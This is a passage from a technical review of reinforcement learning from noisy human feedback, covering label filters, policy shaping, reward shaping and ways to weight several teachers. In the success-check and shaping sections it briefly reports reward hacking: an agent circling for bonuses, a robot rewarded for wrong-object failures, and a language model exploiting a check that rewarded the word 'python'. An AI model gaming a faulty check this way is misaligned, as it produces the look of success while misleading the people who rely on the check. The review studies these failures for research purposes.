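| Where the errors fall | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 / 535 | 473 / 466 | 313 / 130 |
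| Similar clips, raw numbers | 517 / 361 | 381 / 399 | 214 / 136 |
| Similar clips, compressed | 663 / 196 | 369 / 490 | 230 / 185 |
| Different torques | 625 / 209 | 440 / 307 | 216 / 127 |
| Close predictions | 498 / 280 | 182 / 322 | 195 / 146 |
| Close predictions and similar clips (raw numbers) | 369 / 391 | 295 / 514 | 156 / 154 |

No method was reliably better. On the Cheetah, errors on close predictions hurt RIME much more than PEBBLE, and with 40% of labels wrong, RIME's return fell to 2 while PEBBLE's was 188. On the Quadruped, RIME was ahead in every row. Returns often varied by more than 100 points between runs, so a single cell is weak evidence. With random flips, the Quadruped figures nearly match those of Cheng and colleagues, but on the Walker RIME trailed, whereas they had found it far ahead.

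The researchers also tested SURF and RUNE, two other methods with no filter. They report that RIME was the best of the four in 6% of cases on the Cheetah, 37% on the Walker and 44% on the Quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did better than that on the Walker and the Quadruped but worse on the Cheetah.

RIME had a higher average return than PEBBLE in 62 of 96 cases, one for each combination of eight kinds of error, four error rates and three robots. It did better in 28 of 32 cases on the Quadruped and 21 of 32 on the Walker, but only 13 of 32 on the Cheetah. RIME's filter helped more often than it hurt, but its success with random flips doesn't guarantee that it will help with another kind of error.

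SURF often did worst. It uses its own reward model to label additional pairs, which can multiply a teacher's mistakes.

### Errors that the model has already learned

A filter like RIME's can find a wrong label only if the reward model predicts the right answer. On a close pair, the model often favors neither answer. If it gives both a probability of 0.5, either label has a divergence of 0.69, which is below the thresholds RIME settled on, so the filter keeps the label whether it is right or wrong.

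When teachers are usually wrong about some kind of pair, the filter makes the reward model's errors worse. Suppose they choose the wrong clip in 80% of comparisons where only the neatness of a landing differs. The reward model learns to give the wrong answer a probability of 0.8. A wrong label then has a divergence of 0.22 and a correct one has a divergence of 1.61, so a filter with a threshold of 0.97 keeps the wrong labels and drops the correct ones. The next update raises the probability of the wrong answer, because almost all the remaining labels favor it. If that probability passes 0.999, the software begins to reverse the correct labels.

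The random-answer floor has the same weakness in a milder form, because it reduces the effect of correct labels but does not remove them. A trusted set can break the cycle, but only if it includes some landings.

Knowing which pairs are likely to be mislabeled also helps. In another test on the Walker, the scripted teacher made its mistakes on pairs of similar clips. The researchers left out the most similar pairs, in proportion to the known error rate, and the agent consistently did better than with RIME alone. Keeping only the most distinct half of the pairs, without using the error rate, still helped when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong.

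### What to try first

These recommendations follow from the results above, though no study has compared all the methods on one task.

| What is known about the errors | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Occasional slips, with an error rate below about 10% | The random-answer floor, set to twice the measured slip rate |
| Random slips on 10–35% of labels | A filter with a warm start, compared with the same method without the filter |
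| Errors on a recognisable kind of pair, such as nearly identical clips | Leave those pairs out, or let teachers call a tie |
| Experts can label at least 50 pairs like those in the training data | Use them to find suspicious labels, and have people check these |
| Teachers share a misconception | Better clips or instructions, then new labels for the affected pairs |
| An error rate of 40% or more | Find out why before training, because more labels and filtering may not help |

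If some teachers are much less accurate than others, estimating each person's reliability may work better than filtering labels one at a time.

### Signs that a filter is deleting good labels

Correct labels on rare behaviour can look just like mistakes. If 95% of a dataset shows the Hopper falling over, the few labels about its first real flip may contradict everything that the reward model has learned. The researcher should therefore record which labels the filter drops or reverses, and look for the following signs:

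- **It removes too many.** If trusted answers put the error rate at 15% and the filter removes 35% of the labels, at least 20% of all labels were correct ones that it removed.
- **Teachers repeat the answer.** Someone who slips at random on 10% of questions will repeat a given slip only 10% of the time. If teachers give the same answer to most of the removed pairs when asked again, the filter is removing real preferences or shared misconceptions.
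- **The removed labels have something in common.** They may come mostly from one teacher, one camera angle or one kind of movement. A sudden rise just after the agent discovers a new movement is especially suspicious.
- **Random deletion works as well.** The researcher can train a second set of agents after deleting the same number of labels at random. If these agents do equally well, the filter isn't separating good labels from bad ones.

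The most direct way to check the filter is to run it on teachers' labels for pairs with known answers, then count how many correct and how many wrong labels it removes. The researcher should keep these labels out of training. Some of the pairs should show rare behaviour, since a filter can do well on ordinary clips and still delete every label about the first successful flip.

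## Limiting what feedback controls when success can be checked

A filter rarely catches every wrong label, and any it misses affect the reward the agent maximises. In some tasks, a sensor can confirm success, such as a door being open or a peg being in its hole, so nobody has to infer the goal from labels. But an untrained robot almost never opens the door. In simulated tests in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), many agents rewarded only for success never reached the goal and so learned nothing. Feedback can guide such an agent to its first successes, and because the sensor still determines what counts as success, wrong labels mainly slow learning.

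### Feedback as evidence about an action

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method called Advise for agents that already receive a reward from the task. After an action, the teacher may say "right" or "wrong". Advise treats each judgment as evidence about whether the action was right in that situation, whereas TAMER-style methods often turn it into a reward.

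Suppose each answer is correct with probability $C$, and let $d$ be the number of "right" answers minus the number of "wrong" ones. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{action is right}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

With $C = 0.7$ and $d = 3$, this is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93. Five "right" and two "wrong" answers give the same value, because the result depends only on the difference. An action without feedback stays at 0.5. With several teachers, each can have their own value of $C$.

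The agent multiplies these probabilities by those it has learned from the task's rewards, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose it has no preference yet between turning left and turning right, and the teacher has wrongly praised left three times. The agent then turns left 65% of the time. Later, when what it has learned from rewards would make it turn left 1% of the time, the same praise raises that to only 2%.

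Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. They scored the total reward during learning on a scale where 0 is the same as learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum. When the teacher was always right but commented on only 10% of actions, Advise scored 0.21 in Pac-Man and 0.16 in Frogger, while turning the same feedback into extra reward scored 0.14 and 0.03. When the teacher commented on every action but was right only 55% of the time, Advise scored −0.01 and 0.02, so the feedback made almost no difference. Turning that feedback into extra reward scored −0.47 and 0, which was clearly worse in Pac-Man than having no teacher. When the teacher commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise did best in Frogger, but another method beat it in Pac-Man.

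In theory, even feedback that is 55% correct helps once enough of it accumulates, provided that errors are independent. If an action receives 55 correct and 45 incorrect answers, the formula gives 0.88. But someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it every time. If a good move has a net score of −10 with $C = 0.7$, an agent with no preference of its own would try it only about once in 2,400 visits, and so would rarely get the experience needed to correct the teacher's error.

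The agent also needs an estimate of $C$. In one test where the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 removed most of the benefit. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

### What changed with real teachers

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set $C$ to 0.7 without measuring it. The table shows the agent's average score over 1,000 games of learning on two boards.

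| Source of feedback | One board | Other board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers did better than the simulated teacher, which accepted only one way to win and marked other winning moves as wrong. The volunteers could approve of several good strategies. The comparison is therefore better evidence of that simulated teacher's weakness than of people's accuracy.

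The volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of actions. Counting silence as "good" made the agent learn faster, even when the researchers had told them that silence meant "bad". But the recorded games were much better than random play, and labelling every action "good" also worked better than labelling every action "bad". The result may reflect the quality of the recordings rather than what people mean by silence. An untrained agent makes far more bad moves, so counting silence as "good" could harm its learning.

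### Policy shaping with a neural network

Advise counts the answers for each action in each situation. This works on a small grid, but a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same situation twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz therefore trained a neural network to predict which actions are right (*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*). The network's loss assumes each label is correct with probability $C$, the same correction as the random-answer floor.

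They also made the teacher's influence fade. The network's probabilities can range from 0 to 1 at first, but the permitted range shrinks towards 0.5. At one of the rates they tested, it is only 0.475 to 0.525 after 100,000 steps. The agent can then try again even a move that the teacher has always judged bad.

In tests on a simulated arm, the researchers averaged results over 100 random settings, because tuning a method with human feedback is impractical for most projects. With perfect feedback, overall performance was 16% higher than without feedback. With 75% correct feedback it was 4% higher and with 60% it was 2% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. With 60% correct feedback, a method based on TAMER performed 6% worse than no feedback, a statistically significant difference. The teacher was again a program, and the new method was given the program's true error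 rate.

### Letting comparisons choose where to explore

Feedback can also choose where an agent practises without judging its actions. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, call their version of this idea HuGE, for Human Guided Exploration. It repeats three steps:

1. The teacher sees two situations that the agent has reached and picks the one closer to the goal. A network trained on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model estimates how far each situation is from the goal.
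2. The software picks a situation that the agent has already reached, favouring those that seem close to the goal. The agent returns there and then tries random actions.
3. The agent learns from each attempt as if it had meant to reach the situations it actually reached. An attempt that leaves a microwave half open is a valid example of how to half-open a microwave, whatever the teacher thought of it.

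The third step doesn't use the comparisons, so a wrong one can send the agent to a useless place but can't teach it that the place is the goal. The software also sometimes picks situations that seem far from the goal, in case the estimates are wrong. In simulations with added label errors, agents took longer but still solved the task. Real projects have limited time, though, and an agent could spend all of it exploring in the wrong direction.

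In the largest test with people, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 labels to help train a simulated robot to open a slider, a microwave and a cabinet in a kitchen. The researchers suggested that each volunteer give 30 labels, which took less than two minutes on average. The robot learned better from the volunteers' labels than from scripted labels based on a simple measure of distance. It also did better than with 1,670 labels from four people, but the larger group had provided 60% more labels. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so they may have been more careful than paid crowd workers.

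Torne and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with one person labelling each. The arm learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 labels. This training took 20 hours according to the paper's main text, but about 30 according to the appendix. The arm learned to draw the letter U in six hours with 150 labels. Both policies started from five demonstrations, so the comparisons explain only part of what the arm learned. There was no automatic measure of how good a U was, so two people scored the drawings from 0 to 10.

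HuGE suits tasks that people can define by their end result, such as opening a microwave. It is a poor fit for a backflip, because the robot may finish where it started and what matters is how it moved.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A third approach does turn feedback into reward, but in a form that can't change which policy is best. Ordinary bonuses can cause the praise loop described earlier. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal circled repeatedly to collect bonuses for progress.

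Potential-based shaping prevents this by charging the agent for losing progress. A function $\Phi$, called the potential, estimates how promising each situation is. When the agent moves from situation $s$ to $s'$, it receives the task's reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts later rewards. Over an episode of $T$ steps, all the intermediate terms cancel:

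$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does in between.

Suppose for simplicity that $\gamma = 1$, and that the potential is 0.2 at the start and 0.6 beside the door. Approaching the door earns 0.4, and backing away loses 0.4. Opening the door earns the task's reward of 1 and ends the episode, for a total return of 0.8. If the agent fails to open it, the total return is −0.2. The difference between success and failure is still 1, so the best policy stays the best even if the potential is nonsense. The potential has to be zero at the end of the episode because otherwise an agent that stopped beside the closed door could keep the 0.6.

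The potential can change as new labels arrive, provided that each bonus uses the potential as it was when the agent left one situation and as it was when the agent reached the next. This complicates learning from stored experience. Bahrpeyma explains that recomputing only one of the two terms breaks the cancellation, and that recomputing both with the current potential gives a bonus that is valid at that moment, though the target keeps changing. Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored bonuses after each update.

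### Learning when every label is wrong

Müller and Kudenko learn the potential from comparisons of single images. A small vision-language model, which processes images and text, normally labels these comparisons. To measure the effect of errors, they replaced it with a scripted teacher of fixed accuracy and trained a simulated arm to open a door, with 20 runs at each accuracy level.

The agent learned to open the door even when every label was wrong. When fewer than 50% of labels were correct, it started more slowly than an agent rewarded only for success, because the potential rewarded it for staying away from the goal. It learned clearly faster once accuracy reached 60%. By the end, every agent trained with feedback was ahead of the one rewarded only for success, including the agent whose labels were all wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a push in the wrong direction may have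 made it explore more. This benefit could easily disappear in a task where the wrong direction is a dead end.

They also tested adding the learned reward directly to the success reward, without the cancellation, using labels from the vision-language model that were between 48% and 75% correct, depending on the task. This interfered with learning in three of the five tasks in the main comparison, whereas shaping sped up learning in all five.

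The mathematical guarantee covers only which policy is best, not whether or how soon an agent finds it. Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well agents learned, although in theory it should make no difference.

### Human corrections on real robots

In recent work on real robots, people usually help by taking over the controls, while the reward comes from success alone. A common starting point is HIL-SERL, which stores human corrections alongside the robot's own experience. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that HIL-SERL takes a lot of human labour, because someone has to keep intervening throughout training.

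Corrections can be wrong too. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated robots. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. The method therefore gives the robot a bonus for corrected steps without assuming the corrections are ideal.

Reinforcement learning normally passes value back to earlier steps, so the bonus would teach the robot to value the mistakes that made the person step in. Q-OIL prevents this with two networks that estimate future reward. The first learns only from task success. The second adds the bonus for a corrected step but uses the first network's estimate for everything after that step. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer, but the policy also gets a small, constant push to copy the corrections, so human errors can still have some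 influence at the end of training.

With a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials, while the same method without the bonus never succeeded. In a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of trials and the method without the bonus in 30%, with only ten trials each. With Q-OIL, the person controlled the robot for 18% of training steps instead of 25% in the bottle task, and for 11% instead of 24% in the pouring task.

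Other studies report less human work. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the share of steps under human control fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer interventions than HIL-SERL on five tasks, with average success up by 8.6%. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a method in which the robot copies human corrections where they are reliable and follows its own estimates elsewhere, which could let it outperform its teacher.

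### When the success check is wrong

All of this protection depends on a trustworthy success signal. If the signal has errors, the agent still maximises it, and good guidance may only help the agent find those errors sooner.

Many automatic success checks are trained networks. In *PAKT* (2026), for example, the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever a classifier's output exceeds 0.85. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) describes such classifiers as unreliable for delicate work, particularly when something blocks the camera's view. It has a person judge success instead, so that person's mistakes directly affect the reward.

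*CriticHack* (2026) shows that a faulty success check can reinforce failures. A simulated robot was trained to open a drawer using rewards from Robometer, a learned visual model. In all five training runs, the robot succeeded more often but also handled the wrong object more often. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion instead, success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures did not increase. In one set of trials, Robometer's success test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

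How much harm an error does depends on whether the agent can find and repeat it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty checks in language-model training, describes a check that wrongly rewarded the word "python". With this check, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit another faulty check that gave the undeserved reward only half the time.

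Researchers who rely on a success check should test it on failures that look like successes, such as a robot hand held between the camera and the object. They should repeat the test during training with clips from the latest policy, using a second camera or a touch sensor that is not used to compute the reward.

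## Combining teachers of unequal reliability

Most tasks have no sensor that can confirm success, so the agent has to learn the goal from labels. A large project needs several people to supply them. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that three well-known language-model projects treated all their labels as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If teachers share a goal and differ only in skill, giving the better ones more weight should help. Nearly all the evidence on how to do this comes from scripted teachers.

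### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose seven teachers judge the same pair of clips, and each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least four of them are:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{7-k} \approx 0.126$$

The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 30% to about 13%. Voting helps less if there are some pairs that every teacher gets wrong. In the table, each teacher is still wrong 30% of the time overall, but some of those mistakes are shared and the rest are independent.

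| Pairs that fool every teacher | One teacher | Vote of 7 | Vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 12.6% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 30% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 20.5% | 20.0% |

Shared mistakes on 10% of pairs barely raise the error rate with seven teachers but more than double it with 15. The error rate cannot fall below 10%, however many teachers vote.

Real crowds seem to share mistakes, since Brown and colleagues' online workers produced few tied votes. Voting can still improve learning from real teachers. Pref-GUIDE did best when it combined the reward models of 50 people by voting.

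### Seven labels on one pair, or one on each of seven

Seven labels take about the same time to collect whether they are spread over seven pairs or all given to one. By the measure used earlier, a label with error rate $e$ is worth $(1-2e)^2$ of a correct one on close pairs. At a 30% error rate that is 0.16, so single labels on seven pairs are worth about 1.1 correct labels. A majority vote of seven such labels has an error rate of 12.6%, so it is worth 0.56 of a correct label. Spreading the labels out is therefore about twice as informative, partly because voting counts a 4–3 result the same as 7–0.

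This calculation assumes that the reward model averages out errors across pairs. The B-Pref results suggest that neural networks often don't, and a network trained on voted labels has fewer wrong labels to memorise. The real advantage of spreading labels may therefore be smaller than a factor of two.

Showing some pairs to more than one person is worthwhile in any case, because researchers can't otherwise measure how much people disagree.

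### When the best teacher beats the vote

A plain majority vote does badly when teachers differ greatly in skill. If three teachers have independent error rates of 10%, 30% and 40%, their majority is wrong 16.6% of the time, which is worse than using the first teacher alone.

A researcher who knows the error rates can multiply odds instead of counting votes. The first teacher's answers are right with odds of 9 to 1, the second's with odds of 7 to 3 and the third's with odds of 3 to 2. If the first picks clip A and the others pick clip B, the odds in favour of A are

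$$\frac{9}{\tfrac{7}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{2}} \approx 2.6 \text{ to } 1$$

so the first teacher outweighs the other two together.

Advise treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about an action, and it can combine evidence from several teachers if each has their own accuracy $C$. Yamagata and colleagues developed this idea for several trainers in 2021. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, their method estimates each trainer's consistency while the agent learns, and the agent can benefit even from a trainer who is systematically wrong. If a trainer's $C$ is 0.2, three "right" answers about an action leave only a 1.5% chance that it is right, so the agent can use those answers as evidence against the action.

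### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Researchers can estimate error rates from agreement alone if several teachers label the same pairs. Record each choice of clip A as +1 and each choice of clip B as −1, with the better clip equally likely to be A or B. If teachers $i$ and $j$ make independent errors, the average product of their answers is

$$(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$$

For the three teachers above, $1-2e$ is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The products are 0.32 for the first and second teachers, 0.16 for the first and third, and 0.08 for the second and third, which correspond to agreement on 66%, 58% and 54% of pairs. The researcher sees only the agreement but can work backwards:

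$$1-2e_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08}} = 0.8$$

This gives an error rate of 10% for the first teacher, and the same calculation works for the other two. It requires more than 100 pairs, because with 100, each product typically varies by about 0.1 by chance, which is more than the product for the two weaker teachers.

Chhan and colleagues apply this idea to larger crowds in Crowd-PrefRL, using a method from 2014 called the spectral meta-learner. The software calculates the covariance of every two teachers' answers and puts the results in a table. It then finds the table's leading eigenvector, a set of values $v_i$, one per teacher, whose products roughly reproduce the table. Teachers with lower error rates get higher values. If $f_i$ is teacher $i$'s answer, +1 or −1, the combined label is

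$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i v_i f_i\right)$$

The weights depend on the assumption that the teachers' errors are independent. Suppose the second and third teachers share a misconception and agree on 75% of pairs instead of 54%, while their error rates and their agreement with the first teacher stay the same. The hand calculation then gives error rates of 34%, 0% and 25%, when the true rates are 10%, 30% and 40%. The best teacher now looks like the worst, because the other two teachers' agreement on shared mistakes counts as evidence that they are accurate.

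### How Crowd-PrefRL performed

Chhan and colleagues tested the method on the Walker with random crowds of 7, 11 and 15 scripted teachers, using 100 crowds of each size. In about 90% of the crowds, the weighted labels contained fewer errors than a majority vote. The difference was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points, and it grew as the teachers' skills became more unequal. The weighted labels were also more accurate than those of the crowd's best teacher in nearly all cases, though a crowd of 15 had supplied 15 times as many labels as that one teacher.

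The researchers then trained agents with two crowds of 15 teachers. In the first, weighting lowered the error rate by about 4 percentage points compared with voting. Agents trained on the weighted labels reached higher returns on the Walker, the Quadruped and the Cheetah, and came close to agents trained on correct labels on the Walker and the Quadruped. In the second crowd, weighting and voting had similar error rates, and agents performed about equally well with either.

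These teachers erred more often on close pairs, but the researchers did not give them a strong shared misconception, so the tests were an easy check of the assumption that teachers err independently. Crowd-PrefRL also requires every teacher to label every pair, which takes many more labels than dividing the pairs among the teachers.

### One trust value per teacher

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* introduces TriTrust-PBRL, which works with a single label per pair. It extends PEBBLE by learning a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each teacher $k$ along with the shared reward model:

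$$P(k \text{ prefers } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(\hat{R}_A-\hat{R}_B)}}$$

With a trust value of 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At 0, it gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred regardless of what the clips show, so the teacher's labels have no effect on the reward. A negative value means the teacher tends to pick the worse clip, and the method counts each of that teacher's answers as evidence for the other clip.

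Trust moves according to how well a teacher's answers match the current reward model. For one label, the gradient of the loss with respect to trust is

$$\left(P-y\right)\left(\hat{R}_A-\hat{R}_B\right)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose A and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reward model favours A by 2 points and a teacher's trust is 0.5, so that $P$ is 0.73. Choosing A gives a gradient of −0.54, which raises trust, and choosing B gives 1.46, which lowers it. For a teacher who picks A 90% of the time, the average is −0.34 and trust rises. For one who answers at random, it is +0.46 and trust falls until it reaches zero, where the two pushes cancel out. Trust in a teacher who always picks B keeps falling and becomes negative.

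### Why the reliable teachers must outnumber the opposed ones

Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves each product $\alpha_k(\hat{R}_A-\hat{R}_B)$ unchanged, so two solutions fit the labels equally well. In one of them, the agent learns the opposite of the task, and collecting more labels doesn't help determine which solution is right.

TriTrust-PBRL relies on the majority to determine which teachers to trust. Training starts with equal trust in every teacher and a reward model that rates all behaviour at zero. The first update is therefore close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry update, and the larger group of teachers determines its direction. Trust then rises for teachers who agree with this direction and falls for the others.

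The researchers checked this with scripted teachers and no agent, in 200 runs per mixture. With three reliable teachers and one who favoured the worse clip, every run found the right solution, but only 36% did when the reward model started with large random values. With one reliable teacher and three opposed ones, every run learned the reward backwards. In tests of all mixtures of ten teachers, training found the right solution about 99% of the time when the reliable teachers outnumbered the opposed ones. Teachers who answered at random had little effect, so the reliable ones don't need to be more than half of the group.

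A real project has a simple safeguard: a few pairs with known answers will show whether the learned reward points the right way.

### TriTrust-PBRL against PEBBLE and RIME

The main tests with agents used four scripted teachers, each labelling different pairs of clips, and ran each method ten times. Three teachers were reliable apart from errors on close pairs, and the fourth favoured the worse clip.

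In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL reached about 85% success, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME, which filters individual labels, reached roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate, and PEBBLE stayed near zero. On the Cheetah, TriTrust-PBRL's return was about 800, while RIME, the best of the alternatives, reached 570. In a door-opening task, TriTrust-PBRL's success rate stayed high while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

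When the fourth teacher answered at random instead, the differences were much smaller, partly because there was less to gain from treating that teacher differently. If all four teachers count equally and the fourth always gives the wrong answer, 25% of the labels are wrong and the dataset is worth 25% as much as a correct one. Ignoring the fourth teacher raises the dataset's worth to 75%, and reversing that teacher's answers raises it to 100%. If the fourth teacher answers at random, the dataset is already worth 56% with equal weighting, and no method can do better than the 75% achieved by ignoring the random answers.

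The test with an opposed teacher is thus the most favourable one for TriTrust-PBRL, and RIME was not designed for such teachers. A real person might reverse every answer after confusing the two keys or misreading the instructions, but careless teachers are probably more common. A teacher who wants something different can also receive a negative trust value, and reversing that person's answers would be a mistake.

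The researchers also tried giving each teacher a learned probability of reversing the answer, regardless of how close the pair was. On the Walker, with two reliable teachers, two random ones and one opposed, this method reached a return of about 850, then dropped to roughly 700 late in training. TriTrust-PBRL stayed at about 950.

The proof that labels determine the reward and trust values, apart from the mirror image and a constant added to all rewards, requires teachers to label some of the same pairs. The agents' teachers had no pairs in common, so the proof does not cover these tests. Their labels were connected only through the shared reward network, which worked here but might not in other tests. Shared pairs collected to measure disagreement would also provide the overlap the proof requires.

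### Teachers with different specialities

Someone who judges a robot's grip well may know little about its gait, and a single trust value would average the person's reliability on the two. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave PEBBLE four scripted teachers, each most reliable on a different range of the robot's states and closer to random elsewhere. The table shows the final returns over five runs, with standard deviations.

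| Who answers | Which pairs | Cart-pole balancing | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | Those on which the reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The most expert teacher for the pair | Those on which the reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| The most expert teacher for the pair | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| The most expert teacher for the pair | A mix of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

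Matching teachers to pairs made a large difference on the Walker. On cart-pole balancing, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, results varied so much between runs that the improvement could be due to chance.

The choice of pairs matters because if two clips fall within different teachers' specialities, no teacher can compare them well. Choosing similar clips avoids this, but the reward model may learn little from very similar clips. That may be why this rule did worse on cart-pole balancing, and why Daniels-Koch and Freedman also tried a mix.

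These tests gave the software every teacher's expertise in advance, which is information no real project has. The researchers left estimating expertise to later work and reported that their first attempts suggested it would be hard. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Czempin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns how each teacher's expertise varies by situation while it learns the reward. However, the method works on data collected in advance and needs a trusted set of labels to decide which version of the model to keep.

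Until such methods mature, a researcher can check each teacher's answers to the known-answer pairs separately for each kind of clip. With 30 such pairs and three kinds of clip, each teacher gives only ten answers per kind, which is enough to identify a teacher who can't judge that kind of clip but not to rank competent teachers.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is sometimes better to ask a less reliable teacher than the most reliable one, because how often a teacher makes mistakes can show how far apart two options are. A perfect teacher always picks the better clip, whether the gap in returns is 0.5 or 5, while a teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks it 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 99% of the time when it is 5. The size of the gap can matter when an agent has to weigh a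 small, certain gain against a large, uncertain one.

Their method asks the teacher whose answer should most reduce the expected error in the current reward estimate. They tested it by learning a user's taste in restaurants from 21 simulated teachers, with 100 questions in each of 100 trials. It clearly beat always asking the most reliable teacher, and it also beat choosing at random. The method tended to ask reliable teachers first, to settle which option was better, and less reliable ones later, to learn how much better it was.

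This result does not justify choosing careless teachers. The method was given each teacher's exact reliability, and the benefit exists only if mistakes become rarer as the gap between the two options grows. If a teacher presses the wrong key 20% of the time on every pair, the mistakes give no information about the size of the gap. A teacher can also convey that size without making mistakes, by saying "much better" or "slightly better".

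Freedman and colleagues also consider when to ask a teacher. In their setting, an assistant each day either recommends a conference to a student or asks one of three simulated professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. It never observes how useful a recommendation was, so it has to learn this from the professors. The assistant plans ahead, weighing what it might learn from an answer against the recommendation it gives up by asking.

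Over 1,000 steps on 20 such problems, this planner earned more than assistants that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. When the software picked the professor at random, the planner usually failed to find the best conference. But the choice of professor was unusually important here, because one professor answered purely at random and another nearly at random. The fixed-period assistants relied on the nearly random professor, who would rank a paper worth 8 above one worth 1 only 52% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much planning would gain over a fixed schedule with a good teacher.

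The planner also needs to know how reliable each teacher is. Freedman and colleagues estimate this by comparing how teachers answer the same question. If a teacher picks the worse option with probability $P$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\beta} = \ln\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

A teacher who is wrong 10% of the time scores 2.2, and one who is wrong 40% of the time scores 0.41. Asking a teacher about the same two clips 50 times worked well in simulation, but a real person would remember their earlier answer. A researcher would have to use many pairs of similar difficulty instead.

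Both selection methods handle only small problems with simple rewards, and Freedman and colleagues consider extending the methods to neural networks a significant engineering challenge. They also warn that biased reliability estimates could lead the software to stop asking certain groups of people for feedback, so that the reward would no longer reflect their views.

### How much additional sources can help

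In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well an agent can learn from several imperfect sources. In each of $K$ episodes, $M$ sources compare the agent's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the agent's behaviour may differ from an ideal judge's, but for any source these differences add up to at most $\omega$ over all episodes. Regret is the gap between the ideal judge's probability of preferring the best policy's behaviour to the reference policy's and its probability of preferring the agent's, summed over all episodes.

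If the agent already knows how its environment works, their algorithm's regret grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

and no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Suppose there are 10,000 episodes and $\omega$ is 50, an average deviation of half a percentage point. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives 150 for one source, 100 for four and 70 for 25, but never less than 50. More sources average out chance errors but can't remove a bias that they may all share. If the bias stays at the same size in every episode, $\omega$ grows in step with $K$, and in the worst case the agent never stops falling short.

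Pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which this method's regret grows as $\omega\sqrt{K}$, which is 5,000 in this example. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons where its current estimates are very uncertain. The results are theoretical and weren't tested on people or scripted teachers, so the numbers show how regret scales but don't predict a particular project's results.

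When the agent also has to learn how its environment works, the regret includes another term that doesn't shrink as the number of sources $M$ grows. Additional sources only relabel behaviour the agent has already produced, and the agent has to act more to learn what its actions do.

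## Handling teachers who want different things

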